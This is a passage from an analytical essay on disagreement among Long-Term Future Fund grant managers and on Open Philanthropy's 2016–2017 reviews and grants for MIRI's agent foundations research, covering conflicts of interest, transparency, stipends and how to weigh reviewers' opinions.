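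The number of doubts in a writeup depends heavily on who wrote it. Habryka had decided to publish his biggest hesitations about the grants he wrote up, and Zhu apparently hadn't, so the writeups don't establish that the fund was more confident in Girardo than in Turner.

### Friends, housemates and colleagues

Srinivasan and Zhu had co-founded a software company. Zhu mentions this as part of Srinivasan's background but does not call it a conflict of interest. Habryka was more cautious about Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 in April 2019 for independent research with John Salvatier. Salvatier was developing techniques for passing skills from one expert to another.

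Habryka said he hesitated more than usual because the committee had made the grant mainly on his recommendation, he lived in the same group house as Flexman, and he hadn't seen evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could verify. But he and others he talked to thought Flexman could become a strong researcher, and Salvatier strongly recommended him. Salvatier had originally asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka preferred to fund Flexman directly so that Flexman could move to other projects if the collaboration didn't work out.

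These doubts were about the applicant and about Habryka's own impartiality. He says much less about how the research would make a catastrophe less likely.

In August 2019 Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who planned to spend a year improving his technical skills to contribute to AI safety. Lynn had been living with Zhu for about six weeks and helping with odd jobs, so the fund included a second assessment from Habryka. Habryka also praised Lynn, citing his capacity for strategic thinking, his success in mathematical olympiads and his work for two summer programmes.

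Habryka's assessment was a reasonable check on favouritism but a weaker one on whether paying a talented person to study would reduce catastrophic risk, because he already knew Lynn, believed that olympiad results were among the best predictors of success in AI safety, and thought highly of the same summer programmes. The fund also did not have another manager assess every grant that involved a friendship. In the same report, Zhu discloses friendships with another grantee, Alexander Siegenfeld, and with the head of a company that received a grant. Benson-Tilsen had recommended Siegenfeld, but neither writeup includes an assessment by another fund manager.

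Later the fund relied on recusal. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI, stayed out of the discussion and vote on CHAI's 2020 grant, and Bergal did the same for AI Impacts, where she worked as a contractor. Recusal protects against favouritism but can exclude the manager who knows most about a project. For example, Gleave was the manager best placed to respond when Habryka questioned CHAI's style of research, but he took no part. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a payout report on 27 grants, lists three for which two of the six managers recused themselves.

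### What readers don't see

Because payout reports leave out nearly all rejected applications, they probably omit most of the sharpest disagreements, such as when one manager loves an application and three think it would do harm.

These six reports also give managers' scores for only one grant, the $35,000 that John Wentworth received in 2021 to test whether AI models naturally pick up the same concepts that people use. Four of the six managers gave the grant the maximum score, a fifth scored it lower and the sixth didn't score it. The fund published this as a highlight of the round, so it is weak evidence of how much the managers disagreed about ordinary grants.

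In 2021 the fund was showing its reports to grantees before publication. This gave the writers a reason to soften their doubts, and they probably softened doubts about applicants more than doubts about fields of research. Disagreements about relevance may therefore look more common in the reports than they were in the managers' discussions.

Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund to anonymise its reports on them. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked it not to publish reports. Zhang and colleagues described one of the anonymous grants, $17,000 for research on the security of new biotechnology, and anonymity may have made it easier to be frank. Zhang, the principal investigator, thought the work was valuable but saw real risks in doing it well, and had to rely on advisers more than Zhang would have liked.

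Shorter writeups leave less room for disagreement. In April 2019 Habryka spent several paragraphs on the strengths and weaknesses of the AI Safety Camp, a programme for aspiring researchers. That November the camp's third grant got three sentences. The Long-Term Future Fund explained that other commitments, including an internal restructuring, had left too little time for detail. Habryka wrote all 15 of that round's short writeups and mentioned no disagreement in any of them. Some reflected the team's consensus more than usual.

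In May 2021 the writeups were long again. Habryka surveyed some past participants of the AI Safety Camp and reported that they had found it useful, but he was still concerned about the lack of mentoring.

By 2024 the fund was explaining only a small share of its grants. Zhang wrote up seven, and the principal investigators reviewed the text. Zhang says about a tenth of the fund's grants are anonymous. If the 25 anonymised grantees made up that tenth, the fund made roughly 250 grants in those 11 months. For most of them, readers got a name, an amount, a date and a short description, usually written by the grantee.

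Three of Zhang's seven writeups mention disagreement among managers about the grant, compared with four of about ninety in the earlier reports. Zhang chose these grants partly because they were interesting, so the higher share doesn't mean that managers had started to disagree more. It may also be higher because Zhang was mostly describing other people's evaluations, and so had less reason to leave out objections than the usual author, who was enthusiastic about the grant.

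### The cost of candour

One explanation for the loss of detail is that hostile comments on the April 2019 report made managers less willing to publish their doubts. On this view, managers learned that the more they explained, the more people attacked them, since two polite sentences about each grant give critics much less to criticize than a detailed account.

Habryka published some statements that were easy to attack. In April 2019 he wrote that he would want to talk to the AI Safety Camp's organisers a fair bit more before recommending another grant. In August he recommended one without that conversation because he had run out of time for it. He then added that some of the feedback he had relied on turned out to be about a different event with some of the same organisers.

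Candour can also be hard on grantees. Anybody who looked up Bye's coaching could find a funder explaining why her testimonials weren't convincing. In 2021 the fund acknowledged that a highly detailed report might make applicants uncomfortable, and encouraged them to apply anyway. Managers also had to keep dealing with the people they wrote about. In April 2019 Habryka recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. He worked in the same building and admitted he was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals there.

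The dates don't fit the explanation about hostile comments well. The next report, in August 2019, was at least as frank as the April one and contains three of the seven disagreements. The writeups became shorter in November, but the fund blamed a lack of time, and they were long again in 2021. Hostility may still have mattered, since people don't usually say that criticism has put them off. Habryka went on writing at length, but it could also have discouraged other managers.

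The main argument for candour is that donors can't hold a fund to account without knowing its reasons. They don't choose the grants and can't measure how much a grant reduced catastrophic risk, so they have to judge the fund mostly by its managers' reasoning. In a 2020 survey, donors rated their likelihood of recommending the LTFF at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some wanted to know how it dealt with conflicts of interest, and the large number of AI grants had surprised others. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, EA Funds planned stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances, and the fund itself planned to publish an outline of its process. Disclosures like the ones about Flexman and Lynn presumably helped donors to ask for these changes.

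Public criticism could also be useful. In the comments on the September 2020 report, a reader asked whether $60,000 for Robert Miles was good value when he had released only four or five videos in the past year. Others replied that he had also made videos for another channel, and that someone else would need years to build an audience that gave each video more than 100,000 views. The reader partly agreed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues themselves listed Miles's low output as a point against a later grant.

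The case for publishing doubts seems stronger when they are about a field than when they are about a person. Habryka could question impact measures in public without doing Turner much harm, and other funders could use his reasoning when considering similar research. Publishing a suspicion that an applicant is unreliable could damage the applicant's career, and the suspicion might be wrong.

The managers didn't all agree about anonymous grants either. By 2024 Zhang had turned slightly against them, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity only because having a public funder can be annoying. Zhang understood why an individual would want anonymity, but thought it left the community less able to judge what was going on. Another manager read a draft and disagreed.

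## What fund managers say they disagree about

Fund managers have also described their disagreements in general terms, when members of the public asked about them. The Long-Term Future Fund held a question session on the EA Forum in December 2020, when it had five managers. In a later session, Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, answered two readers who wanted to know what divided the managers most. (Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh.)

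The managers wrote from memory, and nobody counted how often each kind of dispute came up. Only Zhang, Parikh, Oliver Habryka and Daniel Eth answered the 2023 questions about disagreement. Habryka called his answer a guess, because the managers had been too busy for months to discuss many grants. At that time one manager evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair checked them quickly, so a colleague who would have objected often had no chance to. Zhang said two or three people rated each application, which fits Habryka's account if the chair counts as a rater.

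Managers also had a reason to avoid giving examples of grants they disagreed with. When a reader asked for some, Parikh replied that criticising particular applications might look like "punching down" and could make applying riskier. The sessions are therefore better evidence of what the managers disagreed about than of how often they disagreed.

Several disputes are about how relevant the work is to catastrophic risk. Managers disagree about which AI safety research is worth doing, whether to fund biosecurity, and whether better government, clearer thinking or a slowdown in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. The dispute over independent researchers is mostly about their chance of success, and the one over stipends is about price. Managers also differ over how much to trust endorsements and how to treat risky applicants.

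### Which work would reduce the risk

On 5 September 2023, Zhang wrote that managers sometimes consider research "object-level useless for saving the world" even though it excites one or a few of their colleagues. "Object-level" refers to the research itself, leaving aside benefits such as training a promising researcher. Parikh recalled several conversations about AI safety grants in which colleagues disagreed substantially about which kinds of research would be productive.

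Neither gave an example, but an answer from December 2020 suggests how such disagreements could arise. One manager listed beliefs that would change their funding decisions:

- If an AI system's ability to learn what people want always improved in step with its other abilities, they would be unlikely to fund alignment research.
- If institutions had strong enough incentives to take every precaution, they would be unlikely to fund any work on AI risk.
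- If very advanced AI were certain to arrive soon in the form of large neural networks, they would be unlikely to fund speculative work on other routes to it.

Two managers who differ on one of these points can disagree about whether the work matters even when they agree about every detail of the application.

Disagreements about when advanced AI will arrive may matter less. Eth thought that moving a forecast by a few years would probably not change the fund's decisions. The forum user Greg Colbourn disagreed, arguing that if there is a 10% chance of advanced AI within a year or so, most of the money should go to campaigning for a global moratorium.

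Eth had the impression that managers disagree more when a grant's path to impact is less direct than in technical research, as with some governance work, outreach and forecasting. This seems plausible, because a longer path gives managers more steps to disagree about. A forecasting project reduces catastrophic risk only if the forecasts are accurate, someone in power reads them, they change that person's decision, and the new decision is better. If one manager thinks each of these four steps is 1.5 times as likely as another manager does, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five, compared with 2.25 for two steps.

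Habryka guessed that he disagreed with colleagues most about grants that could cause bad publicity and grants to help people think and reason better. Grants for better reasoning help with AI risk only if the people they train go on to do something useful.

The managers had a similar argument in 2020, when Adam Gleave reported "active debate" about how far the fund should support general improvements in governance. That September the fund had given $50,000 to the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting methods. The center could have used far more, but the managers held back mainly because they were unsure whether its work would help the long-term future as much as something more targeted. Asked in the same session how he would spend $1 billion, Gleave said he would feel reasonably good about giving the center $10–20 million. He apparently hesitated more because a small fund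 had other uses for its money than because he doubted the value of the work.

The managers disagreed about biosecurity in much the same way. In 2020 Gleave was about equally excited by additional work on biosecurity and on AI. In 2023 Eth thought that the fund had made too many biosecurity grants. Parikh replied that it had made most of them when the effective altruism movement had much more money, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Eth accepted this but had noticed that he had given such grants lower votes than his colleagues had, and suspected that they still disagreed about strategy.

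This difference matters more when the budget is small, because managers who rank two causes differently can vote the same way for years if there is enough money for both. In its 2023 post on marginal grants, the Long-Term Future Fund imagined having only $100,000 to spend in six months. Its fictional examples for that budget include $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks working with a biosecurity organisation. The fund warns in a footnote that this grant would be controversial, because some managers and advisers would fund no biosecurity with so little money. Its examples for a $5 million budget include another biosecurity grant, $15,000 to send engineers to a conference, without any such warning.

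### Independent researchers or organisations

In 2020 the managers disagreed about whether people do better work alone or inside an organisation. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues worried more about perverse incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and thought independent researchers tended to be more productive.

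Habryka was more favourable. He thought that much of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited individuals or very small teams, because researchers could publish and discuss ideas on internet forums without an organisation around them.

A reader disagreed with Gleave, arguing that there weren't enough jobs, so failing to get one was weak evidence that somebody couldn't do the work. Bergal agreed and gave this as one reason for being excited about independent research. Gleave largely agreed too, having seen extremely talented people fail to get into AI PhD programmes. He was happy to support people until organisations had room for them, but hesitant about a field where a large fraction of researchers worked independently on a permanent basis.

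By this point the disagreement had narrowed to how long the shortage would last and how good the alternatives could become. Gleave estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while giving new staff proper mentorship. His median guess was that they would still outgrow the supply of new talent within three to seven years. He also said that flourishing communities of independent researchers would change his mind about long-term independent work.

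The managers' differences are easy to overstate. When a forum user later described them as sceptical of independent researchers, one manager objected that hardly any other funder had supported as many. The manager added that independent research is a trap for certain people, which is a reason to examine some applicants more closely.

Most of this is about whether a project will succeed, since a good result is equally useful whether or not its author has an employer. But the complaint about incentives is partly about relevance, as were Habryka's similar doubts about the 2020 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

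### Mentors, endorsements and pay

Sometimes a manager champions a project because they have an inside view that it could save the world, and their colleagues disagree. Zhang also described cases where no manager has such a view, but the applicant has done useful work before or has an endorsement from someone who has. Managers then differ in how much weight they give this outside-view evidence.

This problem often came up with applications near the funding threshold. In the post on marginal grants, Zhang gives the example of a student whose mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, is excited about a project that the managers and some of their advisers are not excited about. The mentor probably knows the topic better than they do. But mentors also tend to like projects that extend their own research, and they lose nothing by recommending one.

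One manager in the 2020 session described their approach to AI safety as fairly unopinionated. They were willing to fund anything that a large enough group of smart researchers would find promising, though they could imagine becoming more opinionated. Habryka doubted Alex Turner's research but recommended the grant for similar reasons. Managers who all took this approach would rarely argue about research, but they could still argue about which researchers to listen to.

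The dispute over stipends was about fairness as much as money. According to Linch and colleagues, the fund's normal policy was to pay about 70% of what a grantee could earn elsewhere. For a doctoral student in computer science who could earn $200,000 at a technology company, that would mean a stipend of about $140,000, several times what many universities pay.

Zhang described how the managers might reason about such a case. A large stipend is expensive, looks strange and breaks with academic custom. But students usually accept low pay partly because they want academic careers and prestige, which most of the fund's grantees don't care much about. They chose graduate school because few other places offer good technical mentorship in areas close to AI safety. Paying them the usual academic rate would also give them less than other grantees whose work might be less valuable.

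Managers disagreed about which principle should settle this. Candidates included expected value, fairness among grantees, equal sacrifice by grantee and funder, and respect for the customs of other fields.

### Disagreement about whether a project does good

The most serious disagreements are about whether a project would do good or harm. A forum user suggested to Parikh that managers' expertise shouldn't matter much, because marginal grants probably differ little in value. Parikh replied that quite a few grants seem marginal to some managers but "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced ones. The more experienced managers may have seen more projects go wrong, or they may have become more cautious.

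A disagreement about sign (whether a project's effect is positive or negative) matters more than one about size, partly because a mistake about size only wastes money, while a mistake about sign can also do lasting damage, as with the invented hacking demonstration.

More money tends to settle disagreements about how much good a project would do, because the funding threshold falls until both managers would approve it. It doesn't settle disagreements about whether a project would do more harm than good. The Long-Term Future Fund said it would refuse projects it expected to do net harm no matter how much money it raised, so a manager who expects a project to do net harm should vote no at any budget.

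Compromise also works badly. If one manager scores a project +4 and another scores it −4, the average is zero, but neither manager thinks the project is worthless. Funding half the amount would halve the benefit or the harm, depending on which manager is right.

A stronger applicant can also widen the disagreement, even though evidence of talent normally makes managers more likely to approve a grant. Suppose one manager values a project's success at +10 and the other at −10. If both give the applicant a 10% chance of succeeding, their estimates of the grant's value are +1 and −1. If a much stronger applicant with a 50% chance proposes the same project, the estimates become +5 and −5.

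In the 2023 session, fund managers disagreed about advocacy for slowing down AI. Lawrence Chan, a new manager, called such work very important and had already supported some through another programme, Lightspeed Grants. Parikh was unsure whether it would do good or harm. One worry was a "compute overhang", in which developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving, and could then make a sudden and dangerous jump when the pause ends. Parikh thought that plans which avoided this were unlikely to succeed. This is a disagreement about relevance, because a successful campaign might increase the risk. Parikh believed few LTFF managers shared these doubts, but had discussed them in depth with only one.

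More often, managers worry about harmful side effects. In 2020 Bergal gave several examples, such as a weak team taking on a coordinating role that a better team would otherwise have filled, or a careless project making policymakers less willing to listen to anyone else. Bergal didn't think most projects were actively harmful. These risks depend heavily on who does the work, so managers can disagree about them even when they agree that the project, done well, would reduce catastrophic risk.

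Gleave estimated that the fund's deliberate caution about serious harm affected fewer than 10% of its decisions, though a larger share in community building, biosecurity and policy. His estimate is one of the few numbers on the subject, but it measures how often caution affected decisions, so it is at best a rough clue to how often managers disagreed about whether a grant would do good or harm.

They also disagreed about how cautious the fund had become. Habryka thought pressure towards lower-risk grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. Gleave considered the fund close to risk-neutral, and said it received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little. He assumed at the outset that most projects do nothing for the long-term future, so he needed strong evidence before he expected much from one. He acknowledged that this reasoning leads to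 much the same decisions as a more optimistic manager who dislikes risk would make.

### Whether disagreement means bad decisions

The most detailed discussion of why managers disagree comes from a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruism community. In 2021 Max Daniel, one of its managers, told a forum user that the two funds might often disagree about each other's grants because people who share broad principles still make different judgment calls. He said large disagreements were "not uncommon" within his own committee, and he saw no reason to expect smaller ones between the two committees.

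The forum user found this surprising. If the funds would routinely want to veto each other's decisions, one of them might be making quite poor ones. Alternatively, the managers might improve their decisions with better methods for reaching consensus, or learn something by working out exactly where they disagreed.

Daniel thought all the funds were generally making good decisions. In his view, some variation was unavoidable because the decisions were hard, like hiring staff, predicting which startups will succeed or choosing which science to fund. Grants for the long-term future posed further problems because an evaluator might have missed a consideration that would change the whole assessment, or be unsure whether a project helps or harms.

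Daniel's comparison explains the disagreement but doesn't show that the decisions were good. If two managers give opposite answers on whether a grant beats the fund's other options, one of them is wrong. Two managers who split on 30% of applications must be wrong on an average of at least 15% each, however difficult the applications are. Whether that is alarming depends on which applications they split on. Errors about projects that are nearly as good as the alternatives do little harm. But if Parikh is right that experienced colleagues think some marginal grants are harmful, a fund can't assume that its errors near the threshold are this minor.

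Daniel agreed that better methods and more discussion could improve decisions, but both took time, and managers had very little of it. He leaned towards less discussion and less combining of opinions. Some LTFF managers had told him that talking through disagreements was very helpful, and he was puzzled that his experience differed. He wondered whether he was bad at getting value out of discussions. The forum user suggested that others might learn more from him than he learned from them.

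Both could be right. In a discussion, a manager may learn a useful fact, such as that a similar project failed last year, or may merely defer to a confident colleague. The LTFF's managers changed many votes during their calls in April 2019, but this doesn't show how many changes were improvements. To find out, a fund would have to record scores before and after discussion and see which better predicted how the grants turned out.

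In 2020 Habryka doubted that the fund could make formal forecasts for many grants, because it takes a long time for five "relatively disagreeable people" to agree on a question that makes sense to all of them. He usually needed at least five to ten hours to write a useful set of forecasts at LessWrong, the forum he runs.

By 2023 the LTFF had largely stopped discussing grants, mainly because it was too busy. Habryka estimated that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. On 6 September Zhang quoted Bergal's description of the change, from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Bergal suspected that the change had also made the work less enjoyable for the managers.

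## Open Philanthropy's reviewers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had at least fifteen people help assess a single organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whereas the LTFF's later managers rarely had time to discuss a grant. Open Philanthropy did this only to decide on a grant, but it published many of the reviews, so they can also be used as a small study of how far evaluators agree.

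### What MIRI was trying to do

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mostly publicised the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, under an agenda called "agent foundations". Its researchers wanted a precise mathematical account of how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions, ignoring how long the calculations would take.

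Most of the work under review was about logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so 10% seems a sensible probability that it is a 7. But standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from the facts. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory allows only 0% or 100%. MIRI wanted rules for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out.

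One paper was about reflection, or how a system can reason about itself. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also have to check proofs, so the old one must reason about a system much like itself. This is hard because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency.

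Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, summarised the case for this work roughly as follows: developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, even small mistakes could be catastrophic, and nobody may be able to correct them once the system is powerful enough. MIRI didn't expect anybody to build an advanced AI out of formal logic. Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that logic was the best tool available for studying reasoners with limited time to think.

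### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- **The reflection paper** implemented a form of self-referential reasoning in HOL, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs.
- **The coherence paper** gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them.
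- **The delay paper** gave an algorithm for predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later.
- **The predictors paper**, an unfinished draft, proposed a new way to define a good approximation.
- **Logical induction**, a result that MIRI had not yet written up, grew out of the coherence and delay papers.

Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the written papers so that two reviewed each one. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

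Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the academics and the advisers different questions. According to an email that Soares reproduces, the academics would judge whether the papers were well argued, new, hard to produce and useful for understanding reasoning under limited computation. He did not ask them whether the work would reduce AI risk. The advisers would judge how much progress each paper made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and separately how useful more work like it would be for reducing AI risk. The LTFF's single score combined these questions.

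The review has some flaws as a study. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher would add, so the sample was not simply MIRI's best work. The four advisers knew the field well, but they were not neutral, because they had their own ideas about which research it needed. They had all just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in machine learning (MIRI, 2016). The reviews were also not fully independent, since one adviser added a better argument for MIRI's approach after talking to the other reviewers.

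Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the reflection, coherence and delay papers. Academics wrote five and advisers wrote four. Only three of the four advisers gave permission to publish, so two adviser reviews of these papers are missing, and readers can't tell whether those were more or less favorable than the published ones.

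### Where the reviewers agreed and where they split

The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed most strongly about one scenario. If deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years, they thought the work was especially unlikely to be useful. (Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

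The reviewers agreed less about how valuable the work might otherwise be. According to Open Philanthropy, some thought solving the problems could be beneficial but progress would be difficult, and some thought versions of the research direction could have significant value if pursued effectively. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longest and tended to be the most optimistic, which Open Philanthropy suggested might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. He had also collaborated with MIRI, which was another reason for choosing papers by newer staff. The LTFF later handled similar conflicts through recusal. Had Open Philanthropy done the same, it would have lost its best-informed adviser.

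Two advisers rated the reflection paper against other approaches to AI safety, which allows the one direct comparison of views on relevance in the published reviews. One called it "fairly typical", about as promising as other research they had seen proposed, while the other called it "less promising than usual".

Both advisers doubted that practical AI systems would ever run into the problem the paper addressed. But the first thought that most safety research rests on speculative assumptions about how AI will develop. This adviser found MIRI's assumptions moderately less plausible than some others, but found the argument that the research would matter if they held significantly stronger. The two differences seem to have roughly cancelled out. The second adviser thought that if the problem did arise, there would be easier ways around it and probably more time to solve it.

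Advisers were similarly unenthusiastic about the other two papers. The adviser who reviewed the coherence paper placed it between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", and the adviser who reviewed the delay paper was undecided between the same two labels. None of the four published ratings is better than typical, but each is for a particular paper, and an adviser who thought a paper contributed little could still see promise in the agenda.

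The academics disagreed more about facts. On the delay paper, one thought an expert such as a junior professor could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write up a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. One knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the other cited earlier results that already covered them. One also found several gaps in the proofs. Yet both concluded that the paper had little significance, so a yes-or-no vote would not have shown these disagreements.

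Reviewers liked the reflection paper much better. Its one academic reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and strongly encouraged follow-up work. One adviser was "really unexcited" about the paper as safety research but thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Of the projects in the review, this one most clearly scored well on quality but badly on relevance.

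Overall, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' discussion by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would get much more done.

### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that an academic would find each paper bad, "meh" or good.

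| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive and well written |
| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Correct but not very interesting |
| Delay | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, gaps in the proofs |
| Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed. He was too pessimistic about the reflection paper and a little too optimistic about the delay paper. He had expected nobody to call the delay paper's result incorrect, but later conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He gave a 20% chance that an adviser would think the coherence paper good for reducing AI risk, and 15% for the reflection paper.

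MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. For example, someone might start with a 50% chance that MIRI had made real progress, and expect reviewers to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 95% of the time if it hadn't. Unfavourable reviews should then lower the 50% only to 46%. If real progress would have left reviewers unimpressed just 40% of the time, the 50% should fall to 30%.

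In 2017, Dewey wrote that the reviews were informative. The reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, and several found the reflection paper novel or impressive, which he would not have expected if they had simply misunderstood or disliked MIRI. The explanation about time also doesn't fit Dewey well, since he had worked with MIRI before and remained unconvinced after 100 hours. Soares took some of the blame, saying he had answered Dewey's questions about which specific AI failures the research would prevent when he should have explained earlier that MIRI didn't choose most of its problems that way.

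Another dispute was about what the reviewers should have been measuring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had written beforehand that the most useful safety ideas would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." Soares agreed that neither the coherence paper nor the delay paper was compelling alone. He saw the discovery as the incompatibility between the obvious methods in the two papers, and working on that incompatibility had led to logical induction. He had counted the papers as one result, but the reviewers assessed them separately.

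This is a fair complaint about the sample, but the reviewers also objected to the theory itself, not only to the difficulty of the proofs. One academic listed five reasons why the coherence paper's central definition might not help anyone who has to make decisions with limited time. For example, a decision-maker who stops the algorithm early cannot know how close its answer is to the final one. A longer conversation would not obviously have resolved these objections.

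Soares thought that two beliefs explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than the advisers were about anyone's ability to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought, more than they did, that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI developers build first. Both disagreements are about relevance, and reviewing more papers would not have settled them.

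### From disagreement to a sum of money

Open Philanthropy had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. It felt one could make a case for any figure between $0 and $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget.

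Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its funding needs. The amount was also similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give academic researchers near the top of the field.

Much of the case for giving MIRI any money rested on reasons other than the five pieces of work. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it should get some money in recognition. MIRI might also bring more people and more varied ideas into a small field. Its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved something for that. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

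The doubts about relevance helped the case for a grant in one way. Open Philanthropy wasn't confident in its own assessment, because so few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, since other funders were unlikely to do so. But the $500,000 mostly reflected things other than the reviewers' opinion of the research, so somebody who saw only the amount might wrongly conclude that they were moderately keen on it.

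### Dewey's estimate

Very few funders put a number on relevance, but Dewey did so in 2017. He gave about a 20% chance that MIRI's line of research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and researchers had done relatively little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other approaches into account, and considered that the figure that should matter for decisions.

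His main alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this would fit current AI methods much better. He also knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He expected that more AI researchers would be enthusiastic about the work if it were very promising.

Dewey didn't always treat a lack of enthusiasm as a bad sign. Few philosophers had supported MIRI's work on decision theory either, but he believed it was a significant advance, mostly because the handful he knew to have examined it seriously thought so. He attributed the others' indifference to social dynamics and poor communication. He had no comparable group of experts vouching for the agent foundations work as AI research.

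Dewey's 10% also partly reflects deference to MIRI's researchers. He respected them, and their optimism made him unwilling to go as low as 1%. Without that optimism, his estimate would presumably have been lower, so it is not independent of MIRI's.

Other Open Philanthropy staff, the technical advisers and MIRI staff commented on Dewey's draft. Many disputed his arguments or probabilities, and some commenters contradicted each other. Dewey found some of the objections plausible and thought it very likely that parts of the draft were mistaken or badly calibrated, but he published it largely unchanged so that people outside this small group could respond. The commenters didn't publish their own probabilities with it, so readers can't tell how much the estimates varied.

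Even if the reviewers had agreed on 10%, that would not have settled how large a grant should be. Dewey was excited to support some of this research because almost no one else would, but he thought other safety work did more to bring AI researchers into the field. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### The 2017 renewal

That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous rate and close to the $1.5 million it had rejected in 2016.

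Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

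On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable. It had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

There is a good case that Open Philanthropy was right to change its view. If the absence of distinguished supporters counted against MIRI in 2016, the arrival of one had to count in its favour. The new reviewer had also judged a more important result than the papers the academics had seen. And a funder that accepts many failures for a few great successes should give a lot of weight to whether one excellent judge sees a possible success.

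But how much one good review should count depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked, which it didn't disclose. Suppose it started with Dewey's 10% chance that the work was valuable, and that an outstanding researcher would write a glowing review 30% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. If Open Philanthropy asked one person and got a glowing review, its estimate should rise to 25%. If it asked ten and exactly one review was glowing, the estimate should fall to about 3%, because valuable work would usually have impressed more of them.

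A good reviewer may have noticed an argument that the others missed, in which case it would be a mistake to just count the reviewers' verdicts. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because Open Philanthropy's explanation describes the reviewer's credentials but not their arguments.

The reviewer and the work also changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the change in assessment came from better research and how much from a more sympathetic reader. Open Philanthropy could have separated the two by sending the logical induction paper to the 2016 academics, or the older papers to the new reviewer.

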